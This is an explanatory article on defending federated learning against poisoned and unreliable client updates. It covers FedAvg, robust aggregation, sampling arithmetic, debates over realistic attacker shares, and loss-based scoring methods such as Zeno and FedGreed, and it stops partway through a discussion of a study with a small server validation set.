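# Score-based client selection in federated learning: filtering poisoned and unreliable updates, and its trade-offs

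## How federated learning works and how poisoned clients harm it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. A central server sends a model to many clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back the changed model, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016; published at the AISTATS machine-learning conference in 2017) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). McMahan, Moore and colleagues worked at Google and had phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is good training data that few would want to upload. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning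 attacks and defences, lists several uses of federated learning, including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit ratings for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank.

Because the data stays on the clients, the server cannot check it. A client may hold mislabelled records, or its owner may want to sabotage the model, and either way the server receives only a long list of numbers. One response is to score each client, or each update it sends, on how useful or trustworthy it is estimated to be. The server then uses the scores to decide which clients train and whose updates count.

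### One round of FedAvg

K stands for the number of clients, n_k for the number of training examples client k holds, and w(t) for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at the start of round t. A round goes like this.

1. The server picks m of the K clients at random.
2. It sends them w(t).
3. Each chosen client cuts its data into small batches and, batch by batch, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the model's error. It usually goes through its data several times.
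4. Each chosen client returns its own version of the parameters, w_k(t+1).
5. The server averages these versions, weighting each client by the size of its dataset:

w(t+1) = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k(t+1)

Here the sum runs over the chosen clients, and n is the total number of examples they hold. The formula in the 2016 paper sums over all K clients even though only m of them have trained, and later papers interpret it differently. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, take it to count every client left out of the round as if it had returned w(t) unchanged. Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, divide by the total weight of the chosen clients alone, as above. With 100 equally weighted clients and ten chosen, the first version moves the model only a tenth as far per round as the second, and it shrinks the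 effect of a bad client's update by the same factor.

Clients do so much work between messages because communication is the slow part. McMahan and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, using ten of 100 clients in each round. The network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each client took one training step per round, but only 20 rounds when each client took 300 steps.

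Federated learning systems vary widely in scale. For phones, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 of them in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Researchers call this the cross-device setting. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals, and most of them take part in every round.

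It is often handier to write the same rule in terms of updates, as *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of hospitals as clients, does. A client's update is the change it made, Δ_k = w_k(t+1) − w(t), and the server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old model:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ (n_k / n) · Δ_k

### The objective, and clients whose data differ

All this training has one target. Let F_k(w) be the average loss of the model w on client k's own examples. The global objective is

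F(w) = Σ (n_k / n) · F_k(w)

where the sum now covers all K clients and n counts all their examples. F(w) is the loss the model would have if someone pooled everybody's data in one place, and the aim is to find the w that makes it as small as possible.

If examples were assigned to clients at random, each F_k would equal F on average, and each client's data would be a small, representative sample of the whole. Such data is called IID ("independent and identically distributed"). Real clients hold non-IID data, whose distribution differs between clients because people type different things and hospitals treat different patients.

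Suppose hospital A has 3,000 records, mostly of elderly patients, and hospital B, a children's hospital, has 1,000. The model has a single parameter w, A's loss is (w − 1)² and B's is (w − 5)². The global objective is 0.75(w − 1)² + 0.25(w − 5)², which is smallest at w = 2. There, training at A still moves w down towards 1, and training at B moves it up towards 5. Both hospitals are honest and their data are correct, yet their updates point in opposite directions, and a server that receives only the updates has no direct way to tell why.

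Li and colleagues measure the disagreement as the lowest value of F minus the weighted average of the lowest value each client could reach alone. For the two hospitals, that is 3 − 0 = 3. For IID data, it shrinks towards zero as the datasets grow. Disagreement slows training. When McMahan and colleagues gave most clients only two of the ten digits, training took 229 rounds instead of 20. It still reached 99% accuracy, which they took as strong evidence that plain averaging copes with non-IID data.

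### Unreliable clients and malicious clients

That evidence came from clients that all followed the rules. McMahan and colleagues named corrupted client updates as a practical issue but left them beyond the scope of their paper.

Some corruption is unintentional and comes from unreliable clients, whose data is noisy, mislabelled or scarce. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the examples of a phone whose software scales up pictures from a low-resolution camera and a user who accidentally marks a recommendation as irrelevant. A bug can also invert the pixels of every image on a device, and the server cannot detect this directly because it never sees the images. The survey rates such failures as generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common.

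A malicious client may send anything. Researchers also call it Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component whose output can be arbitrary. It can copy an honest client's behaviour for a while, or coordinate with other malicious clients. It can also adjust what it sends in response to the server's defences, which matters for scoring because an attacker, unlike a client with a broken camera, can react to a low score.

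Malicious and unreliable clients both harm the model through the updates they send, so a score computed from updates may not distinguish them. Experimenters do test them separately. For example, *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) tests unreliable clients by corrupting the training data of 30% of clients, either replacing 50% or 80% of the labels with wrong ones or adding random noise to the inputs. In separate tests, it makes 20% of clients malicious from the first round.

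### Label flipping, model poisoning and backdoors

In **label flipping**, malicious clients change the labels on their training data but leave the training program alone. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each malicious client relabels its pictures of airplanes as birds, so that the shared model learns to mistake airplanes for birds. The attacker needs no special skill or knowledge of the model.

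**Model poisoning** changes the update itself. The simplest form, sign flipping, multiplies the honest update by a negative number, which pushes the model away from what it should learn. Training on poisoned data also produces a changed update, so *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning and conjectures that model poisoning is stronger.

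A **backdoor** makes the model fail on inputs the attacker chooses but leaves its ordinary behaviour intact. For example, an attacker might add a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and label them "bird". The finished model then classifies unmarked cars correctly but labels green cars with the mark as birds. Attackers can plant a backdoor through poisoned data alone, or they can also enlarge the resulting update so that averaging does not dilute it.

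Backdoors and the airplane-to-bird flip are targeted attacks, which corrupt specific predictions while keeping overall accuracy high. Sign flipping is an untargeted attack, meant to ruin the whole model.

### What one bad update does to an average

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data train a model that has one parameter. Nine are honest and send updates close to +1 (0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2), which add up to 9. The tenth sends −20. Without the attacker, the average update would be 9 / 9 = +1. With the attacker, it is (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so the model moves slightly further in the wrong direction than it would have moved in the right one.

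The −20 was an arbitrary choice. If the honest updates add up to 9, the attacker can make the average any value A by sending 10A − 9. Different weights would only change the number it has to send. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), that no rule that takes a linear combination of the updates can tolerate even one Byzantine participant. FedAvg is such a rule, and according to *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) it is the most widely deployed one.

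The attacker can also do harm without an extreme update by overstating its dataset size. The weights n_k / n depend on dataset sizes, which the server gets only from the clients' own reports. If the nine honest clients hold 100 examples each and the tenth claims to hold 900, the tenth gets half the total weight. An update of −1.5 then brings the average to 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila, 2023) describes this attack and a defence that caps the weights.

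A client that can only flip labels has much less influence. It runs the ordinary training program, so its update is an ordinary size. If it sends −1, the average is 0.8 and the model still moves the right way, only more slowly. It would take five such clients out of ten to stop it. The measurements of Tolpegin and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained an image classifier with 50 clients, five per round for 200 rounds, while some clients relabelled dogs as cats. They then measured how much the model's recall on dogs (the share of real dog pictures it labels correctly) fell. Recall did not fall with 2% of clients malicious, but it fell by 3 percentage points with 4%, 25 points with 20%, and 69 points with 40%, when the model recognised no dogs at all. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so someone watching that figure alone could have missed the attack.

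*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites a quantitative study that found poisoning with mislabelled data can be largely ineffective in federated learning because averaging dilutes it. Dilution works while few of the selected clients have mislabelled data, and how often a random draw selects many of them depends on how clients are sampled. Dilution offers no protection against a client that makes up its update instead of computing it by training.

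### Two points at which the server can select

A server that wants to keep the −20 out has two chances in each round.

The server chooses which clients will train before their updates exist, so it can only use information about the clients. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual pattern: the server requests a value from each client, such as its current loss or the time it expects to need, and picks clients using these values, sometimes together with values from earlier rounds. *EvoCSFL* (2026) groups selection methods by where their information comes from. Random selection uses none. History-based methods use past performance; one of them, Oort, favours clients with a high loss, short training times and few earlier selections. Probe-based methods first have clients run a brief trial training, which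 requires extra computation.

Selecting clients before training means rejected clients don't have to train. But the scores rely mostly on values that clients report themselves, and a client with a good record can still send a bad update. Phones may have no record, because the same device seldom trains twice in a population of hundreds of millions. Many of these methods are also designed for speed rather than for detecting attackers. A client with mislabelled data tends to have a high loss, so a rule that selects for high loss can favour that client.

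The later chance comes after local training, when the server filters updates. It can then see each update, unless it uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only their sum. The server can compare the updates with one another or test each client's model on a validation set, a small trusted dataset that the server holds. It turns the result into a score and drops every update that scores below a threshold. In the example with ten clients, a server that drops the update of −20 averages the other nine and gets +1.0.

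By the time the server filters updates, every participating client has used battery and bandwidth, including those whose updates it discards. Gouissem and colleagues consider this waste a weakness of most security-focused selection methods. A system can also combine filtering with selection before training, so that a low filter score in one round counts against a client when the server next chooses who trains.

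### Robust aggregation

The server can also use robust aggregation, which keeps the set of clients unchanged but replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates. The simplest such rule is the median, which is 1.0 for the ten updates above and would still be 1.0 if the attacker sent −20 million. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. With f = 1, it discards the attacker's −20 and an honest client's 1.2, and gives 0.975.

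A real model has many parameters, and both rules treat each one separately. They may discard a client's value for one parameter and use its value for another, so they never accept or reject a client as a whole. Client selection, whether it chooses who trains or filters the updates afterwards, gives the server a list of clients it can keep and reuse, whereas a median gives it only a set of parameters. These rules spare the server from judging individual clients, but Gouissem and colleagues object that malicious clients remain in the system and keep some influence on the model's direction.

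Usage is looser than these definitions. Zhang and colleagues separate robust aggregation from outlier detection, which removes abnormal updates, but *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses "Byzantine-robust aggregation" for schemes that filter, select or reweight updates. The two categories can also overlap. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, scores every update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and outputs the one with the lowest score. Most authors class it as robust aggregation, though in effect it is a filter that keeps a single client's update.

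## Random client selection and when plain averaging is enough

The median and the trimmed mean work only while malicious clients send fewer than half of a round's updates. If the server picks clients at random, chance determines whether a round stays under that limit. But random selection needs no scores, history or validation set, so a scoring system has to perform enough better to justify the extra work. How well random selection performs depends mostly on how many clients the server samples and how many of them an attacker controls.

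### How many attackers a random sample contains

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten for each round. It can pick ten clients from 100 in C(100, 10) ways, about 17.3 trillion. To end up with exactly j malicious clients, it must pick j of the 20 malicious ones and 10 − j of the 80 honest ones, so the probability is

P(j) = C(20, j) · C(80, 10 − j) / C(100, 10)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. For j = 6 it gives 38,760 × 1,581,580 / 17.3 trillion, or 0.354%. The same sum for the other values of j gives:

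| Malicious clients among the ten | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 26.8% |
| 2 | 31.8% |
| 3 | 20.9% |
| 4 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 or more | 0.39% |

The chance of selecting a malicious majority of six or more clients is 0.39% in a single round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.00393)^500, or about 86%.

Five malicious clients out of ten are enough to control the median. The median of ten numbers is the midpoint between the fifth and the sixth, so if five clients send −20 and the lowest honest update is 0.8, the median is −9.6, and the attackers can push it as far as they like by sending more extreme values. Five or more malicious clients are selected in 2.5% of rounds, or about 13 rounds in 500. A single malicious client can steer a plain average, and at least one is selected in 90% of rounds.

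Halving the number of malicious clients from 20 to 10, or doubling the sample from 10 to 20, cuts the chance that attackers make up at least half the sample from 2.5% to about 0.07% per round. With either change, the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is still more than one in four.

These figures assume that every round is an independent draw. In practice, clients come and go, and if honest clients drop out more often than malicious ones, attackers will make up a larger share of the sample than of the population. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that defences relying on clients' histories typically assume independent draws too.

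### How large the sample has to be

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients a server must sample to be safe for a whole training run. They study FedAvg with the average replaced by a robust rule. Let B be the number of malicious clients among K, m the sample size, T the number of rounds, and c the number of malicious updates that the rule is set to tolerate, which must be below m/2. With probability at least p, no round exceeds c if

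m ≥ min{ K, ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(c/m, B/K) }

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares two biased coins, one that lands "malicious" with probability x and one with probability y:

D(x, y) = x · ln(x/y) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

D(x, y) is zero when x = y and grows as they separate. By a standard bound, the chance that a sample of m clients contains a malicious share of x or more, when the true share is y, is at most e^(−m·D(x, y)). Summing this bound over T rounds and requiring the total to stay below 1 − p gives the condition. The bound shrinks exponentially as the sample grows or as the gap between the tolerated share and the true one widens.

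In the example above, with a tolerance of four in ten, D(0.4, 0.2) is 0.105. The condition then requires 103 clients for 99% safety over 500 rounds, but the server has only 100.

Because m and c appear on both sides, Allouah and colleagues also derive two simpler thresholds. Above the lower one, some safe tolerance c always exists. Above the higher one, the error left after training is within a constant factor of the best possible. For 500 rounds and 99% safety, their formulas give:

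| Malicious share | Smallest safe sample | Sample for near-optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,664 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 40% | about 600 | about 1,220 |

Population size matters only because a server cannot sample more clients than exist. A sample of 57 is therefore as safe with ten million phones as with 1,000, and systems that train 50 to 5,000 phones per round are already near or above the lower threshold for shares up to 20%. A federation of 100 clients would have to use more than half of them every round to reach a sample of 57.

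The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, especially for small federations. For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, a direct hypergeometric calculation shows that a sample of 27 is enough, with about a 0.3% chance of at least one bad round in 500. Allouah and colleagues also prove that samples smaller than the threshold by more than a constant factor fail too often, whatever tolerance the server sets. To use these results, the server must know an upper limit on B.

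### The error that remains

A large enough sample keeps attackers in the minority, but they still do some harm. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, part of the error shrinks towards zero as training goes on, as it would in FedAvg without attackers. The rest never goes away, and it is proportional to

(c/m) · (σ²/E + ζ²)

σ² measures the noise in a client's training steps, which comes from using small batches of data, and E is the number of steps a client takes before reporting back. More local steps average out the noise, so this part shrinks. ζ² measures how much honest clients disagree: it is the average squared distance between one client's gradient (the direction and steepness of its loss) and the average gradient of all honest clients. For the two hospitals with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 5)², counted equally, ζ² is 16 at every value of w. No amount of local training reduces it.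 An attacker can hide inside that disagreement.

Extra clients eventually stop helping because of the factor c/m. The server's tolerance must exceed the true malicious share by a margin that covers unlucky samples, and this margin shrinks as the sample grows. With 20% of 1,000 clients malicious, 500 rounds and 99% safety, the server must tolerate 49% malicious updates in a sample of 57, 35% in a sample of 186 and 29% in a sample of 500. The tolerance cannot fall below 20%, however many clients the server samples. In ordinary FedAvg without attackers, the main error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mT), so each additional client keeps improving the result.

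Allouah and colleagues tested the sampling threshold on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer. They used 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, for 500 rounds, and varied the sample size from 1 to 56 clients. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than about 30 clients. That threshold is well below the 57 from the formula and close to the value from the exact calculation. The failure was partly a result of the experiment's design, because the experimenters let malicious clients reset every model parameter to zero whenever they exceeded the tolerated number.

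Another test varied the number of local steps from five to 35 on FEMNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. More steps raised accuracy against the stronger attacks, as the σ²/E term predicts. The CIFAR-10 clients drew their data from the same distribution, so only the FEMNIST runs include the disagreement that ζ² measures.

### Surviving a round with a malicious majority

Another approach is to limit the damage from bad rounds rather than avoid them. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, which clips the change in each client's gradient from one round to the next. Even if every sampled client is an attacker, they can then move the model only a limited distance.

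Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, take a different approach: their server never aggregates the sample alone. It stores a vector for every client, the client's momentum, which is a running average of its past gradients. In each round it picks each client independently with probability s. For a client that trains, with new gradient g_k(t), the momentum becomes

v_k(t) = (1 − a·s) · v_k(t−1) + a · g_k(t)

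For a client that sits the round out, the server shrinks the stored value instead:

v_k(t) = (1 − a·s) · v_k(t−1)

The parameter a sets how much weight a new gradient gets. The server then applies a robust rule to all K vectors, fresh and stored, and updates the model with the result. If six of the ten clients in a round are malicious, the rule receives ten fresh vectors and 90 stored ones, and only 20 of the 100 come from attackers. The share of malicious vectors is always the share of malicious clients in the whole population. However, every malicious client influences every round, even when the server did not pick it.

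A client's stored value shrinks by the same factor, (1 − a·s), whether or not the client trains in that round. If it shrank only in rounds when the client trained, random selection would add more noise to the momentum, making attackers harder to detect.

Otsuka and colleagues prove that the lasting error does not grow as the server samples fewer clients. The proof requires all clients to take part in the first round and holds only when a small share of them is malicious. In their worked example, the limit on that share is 1/(600(1 − s)), where s is the fraction of clients sampled per round, or about 0.19% at s = 0.1. Their experiments use a share about a hundred times larger, with five malicious clients out of 25. At s = 0.1, a round includes two or three clients on average. FedAvg sampled a malicious majority during the first pass through CIFAR-10 and collapsed, even when a robust rule replaced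 the average. Delayed momentum kept training and reached the highest accuracy in most settings, although it did badly with some robust rules.

The method stores one vector the size of the model for each client, which is manageable for 25 hospitals but not for a hundred million phones. It also needs these vectors to be reasonably recent, but a phone may train only once.

### The case that attackers are too few to matter

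All of these calculations take the malicious share as given, and researchers often assume 20%. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argued that this is far too high for real systems. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of clients would control 250 million phones. To edit updates directly, the attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, or rent a large network of hijacked ones. They would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone able to do all this could make more money from bank fraud.

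Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore proposed 0.1% as a realistic upper limit for clients with poisoned data and 0.01% for clients that send made-up updates. Both figures come from surveys of the field and conversations with practitioners. They tested them with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, 25 to 50 per round, under plain averaging:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | 0.1% with poisoned data | 0.01% with made-up updates |
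|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives different figures for FEMNIST, with drops of about 5 and 2 points from 82.3%. The model still works on either set of figures, and the paper's explanation is that most rounds contain no attacker.

However, their accuracy measure makes plain averaging look better than it is, because they report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplies its update by an enormous number such as 10^20, and one such update ruins the model. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 sampled per round, an attacker appears in about one round in 200. The model may have trained well by then, so its best accuracy stays high, but the server has a usable model only if it kept an earlier copy.

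The stronger part of their case concerns a defence called norm-bounding. The server sets a maximum length τ for an update and scales down any longer update. With τ = 1.2 in the example with ten clients, the attacker's −20 becomes −1.2 and the average is 0.78, compared with +1.0 without the attacker. Norm-bounding takes the same order of magnitude of server computation as plain averaging, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation with thousands of clients per round. At the proposed shares, norm-bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all kept the loss to 1 point or less. Over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending made-up updates, norm-bounding lost less than 5 points and the other two lost nothing. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also reduced the effect of data poisoning on its own.

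In these tests, the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference when the server used a robust rule. This is compatible with Allouah and colleagues, because only 1% of clients were malicious, a share for which sampling ten clients is enough, and every sample had at least 25. With plain averaging, larger samples gave worse results because they were more likely to include an attacker.

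Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that made-up updates are implausible when the clients are hospitals or banks. An attacker would have to break into a professionally run institution and stay there, or the institution would have to breach a contract. In their tests, data poisoning by a few of the institutions' customers had no effect, even with plain averaging.

### Fake clients and the replies since

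The 2022 argument assumes that attackers have to take over real devices and that the provider can keep fake accounts out. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, dropped the second assumption, although Houmansadr co-wrote the 2022 study. They accept that Gboard and Siri can keep out fake clients, which are software running on rented machines, but an app built on less protected software may not. If hijacked devices are assumed to cost $1 each and one in 100 runs the target app, taking over 100 real clients costs $10,000, while creating 112 fake ones costs $112.

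The experiments used CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 genuine clients, 25 per round, and the median as the robust rule. With 10% of clients malicious, fake clients cut the best accuracy to 49.0% and hijacked real clients cut it to 33.1%. In the 2022 tests, which also split CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients, the median reached 84.2% without an attack. An attacker with a little real data did nearly as well as one with a lot. In one attack, a single hijacked client supplied examples for an image generator, which made training data for 249 fake clients. This brought the malicious share to 20% and cut accuracy to 13.3%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The attack cost $250. Norm-bounding also failed to protect the model, with accuracy falling to 41.7% when 10% of clients were hijacked.

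The results at 10% also show how large the lasting error can be. With 25 clients per round and 10% of clients malicious, a malicious majority would occur less than once in a million rounds, and the runs lasted 2,000. The attackers did the damage while in the minority, by sending updates designed to shift the median as far as possible. A sample that passes the test of Allouah and colleagues can therefore still produce a poor model, which leaves room for better filtering to help.

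Later papers disagree about what share of clients to assume is malicious. *FedGuard* (2025), which proposes a defence for a malicious majority, cites a 2019 study for the claim that more than 90% of registered accounts may be compromised in some mobile operating systems. Compromised accounts are not the same as clients in a training round, and Shejwalkar and colleagues had already argued that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its account security before deploying federated learning.

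*XFED* (2026) acknowledges that coordinated attacks are hard to run because they need a command server and synchronized clients. Its attackers don't communicate, but they still cause large losses against robust aggregation rules in simulation.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) largely agree with the 2022 study. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they list, all offer FedAvg and only three include a defence such as Krum. They also argue that random selection makes attackers weak, because an attacker would need to control 71 of 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a sample of ten. But an attacker doesn't need four in every round. With 20 malicious clients, 11% of rounds include at least four, and a single malicious client is enough to corrupt a plain average.

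Chen and colleagues call it realistic for 1% to 10% of clients to be malicious, which is also far above the limits proposed in 2022. At 10%, two-thirds of their ten-client rounds would include at least one attacker. They tested plain averaging with 100 clients whose data, computing power and connections differed, and their published results cover only backdoors. Several attacks that looked strong under idealised conditions became unreliable, especially on tabular data. Several backdoors still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

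## Scoring clients by how well their models perform

The most direct test of an update is to apply it and measure how well the resulting model predicts. Unlike a median or a trimmed mean, this test can still work when most clients are malicious, because a harmful model does badly on good data no matter how many other harmful models arrive in the same round. Finding good data is the hard part. The server may hold a validation set, or it may ask clients to test the model on their own data and report the result. Contribution scores use the same kind of measurement to estimate how much worse the model would be without a particular client.

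### Zeno: loss reduction minus a penalty for size

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed an early form of the server's test, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2019. Let f_S(w) be the average loss of model w on the server's validation examples. In the notation for updates used above, the score of client k is

score_k = f_S(w) − f_S(w + Δ_k) − ρ · ‖Δ_k‖²

The first two terms measure how much the update lowers the loss. ‖Δ_k‖² is the sum of the squares of the update's entries, and the constant ρ sets how much the update's size reduces the client's score.

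Suppose the model has one parameter, currently at w = 0, the server's loss is (w − 2)², and ρ is 0.1. An honest update of +1 lowers the loss from 4 to 1 and scores 3 − 0.1 × 1² = 2.9. An update of +3 overshoots the minimum and also ends at a loss of 1, but it scores only 3 − 0.1 × 3² = 2.1 because it is larger. An attacker's update of −20 raises the loss to 484 and scores −480 − 0.1 × 20² = −520.

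The server sorts the m updates by score, drops the b lowest and averages the rest. As long as b is at least the number of malicious clients, the kth-best update it keeps scores at least as high as the kth-best honest update. A malicious update can enter the average only if it scores at least as well as an honest update it displaces. The method therefore tolerates a malicious majority, in theory all clients but one.

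Setting b high as a precaution increases one term in the error bound that Xie and colleagues prove. The term is proportional to (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)², where q is the actual number of malicious clients. With 20 clients and no attackers, this expression equals 0.05 if the server drops nobody and 4.1 if it drops 12.

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. When 12 of them reversed the sign of their gradients, plain averaging, the median and Krum all failed, and only Zeno kept training from collapsing. When eight did so, plain averaging still performed well, because the honest majority outweighed them. Zeno's scoring also took little computation, because the server measured the loss on only four images per round. Testing the 20 clients' updates and the current model took 84 single-image measurements, compared with 190 pairwise distances for Krum.

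Zeno was designed for distributed training, in which a coordinator may own the data and hand it out to worker machines. Its proofs assume that the server's examples come from the same distribution as all the workers' data combined. Even in the experiment with non-IID clients, the server had access to the whole dataset, which a federated learning server does not have.

### FedGreed: choosing which updates to combine

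Zeno's server must also decide in advance how many updates to drop. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. One round works as follows.

1. Every client trains the current model and returns its own version.
2. The server measures the loss of each returned model on its validation set and ranks the models from lowest loss to highest.
3. It takes the model with the lowest loss as its candidate.
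4. It averages the next model in the ranking into the candidate, giving equal weight to every model included so far, and measures the loss again.
5. If the loss has fallen, the new average becomes the candidate and the server goes back to step 4. Otherwise it stops, and the old candidate becomes the new global model.

Equal weights also mean that a client gains nothing by overstating the size of its dataset.

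If the server loss is again (w − 2)² and five clients return the models 1.8, 2.3, 2.4, 1.5 and −20, their losses are 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and 484. The server starts with 1.8, the model with the lowest loss. Averaging in 2.3 gives 2.05 and cuts the loss to 0.0025. Averaging in 2.4 gives 2.17 and raises the loss to 0.028, so the server stops and keeps 2.05. This excludes the attacker but also two honest clients, although averaging all four honest models would give exactly 2.0, with a loss of zero. Kritharakis and colleagues describe FedGreed as choosing the best of all the averages formed by adding models in order of loss, which would be 2.0 here, but the algorithm they list stops at the first average that fails to improve the loss.

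The selected model's server loss is never higher than that of any single client's model, including every honest client's. If the server loss never differs from the true loss by more than δ, the selected model's true loss is at most 2δ above that of any honest client's model. However, this bound may be weak when clients hold very different data, because a single honest client's model may then perform poorly.

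Kritharakis and colleagues ran 50 rounds with all ten clients training in each, and started the attacks in round 10. Malicious clients either flipped their labels or added random noise to their updates. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 once five of the ten clients had turned malicious. In the strongly skewed split, most of a client's images come from a few classes. The researchers gave Multi-Krum, which averages the several updates with the best Krum scores, the true number of attackers.

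| Data | Attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | FedGreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly skewed | None | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Mildly skewed | Label flipping | 30.9% | 22.7% | 61.6% |
| Mildly skewed | Noise | 10.8% | 11.0% | 61.6% |
| Strongly skewed | None | 50.1% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Strongly skewed | Label flipping | 25.8% | 20.7% | 37.6% |
| Strongly skewed | Noise | 10.6% | 16.2% | 10.1% |

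When the data was mildly skewed, FedGreed lost less than 4 points of accuracy under either attack and none without an attack. With eight malicious clients flipping labels, it still reached 52.5% accuracy, while plain averaging fell to about 10%. When the data was strongly skewed, noise reduced FedGreed to the level of random guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, three noisy clients out of ten reduced its accuracy to 19.4% under strong skew, while Multi-Krum stayed at 79.8%.

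Kritharakis and colleagues attribute these failures to the weakness of individual clients. A model that an honest client has trained on two or three classes does badly on the server's balanced images, so its loss can resemble that of a model with added noise. A noisy model may then rank first and become the base to which the server adds the others.

### Splitting clients into two groups by loss

An earlier method from the same researchers uses the losses more simply. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server uses 2-means clustering to split clients into a low-loss group and a high-loss group. It starts with the lowest and highest losses as the two centres, assigns each client to the centre nearer its loss, moves each centre to the average loss of its group, and repeats until the groups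 stop changing. It then averages the models in the low-loss group.

With the five losses above, this works better than FedGreed because the low group contains all four honest models, which average 2.0. But 2-means splits the clients even when none are malicious. Without the attacker, the remaining losses split into {0.04, 0.09} and {0.16, 0.25}, and the server discards two honest clients. An extreme attacker can also cause the server to accept a moderate one. If a sixth client returns the model 5, its loss of 9 is much closer to 0.04 than to 484, so the client joins the low group.

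The published tests did not include such a mixture, since all malicious clients in a run used the same attack. They used ten clients with IID data, five of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 67.0% accuracy without an attack and between 64.9% and 65.5% under label flipping, sign flipping or noise, while plain averaging fell from 67.3% to 31.8%, 1.9% and 12.2%. Multi-Krum did equally well on CIFAR-10, but under label flipping it dropped to 49.8% on handwritten digits, where clustering kept 98.4%. Because the data was IID, discarding a few honest clients barely reduced accuracy, and the tests provide little evidence about federations whose clients hold different kinds of data.

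The server can also use the measurements to weight clients' updates instead of dropping clients. Németh and colleagues describe a 2022 method that gives less weight to models with low validation accuracy and kept its performance when 10 of 50 clients sent malicious updates.

### When the validation set is small or unrepresentative

The server had generous validation data in both 2025 methods. It scored clients on images from the dataset's own test set, which come from the same source as the clients' images. For FedGreed on CIFAR-10, it used 5,000 images, as many as the average client trained on.

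Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, gave their server much less data. For a CIFAR-10 task, it had 900 images from another dataset, none of them of frogs, which are one of the ten classes. A model trained on those images alone reached at most about 22% accuracy. The researchers split the training data among 1,000 clients and sampled 20 per round. Half of the malicious clients flipped the sign of their updates and scaled them by up to about ten, and the other half flipped labels.

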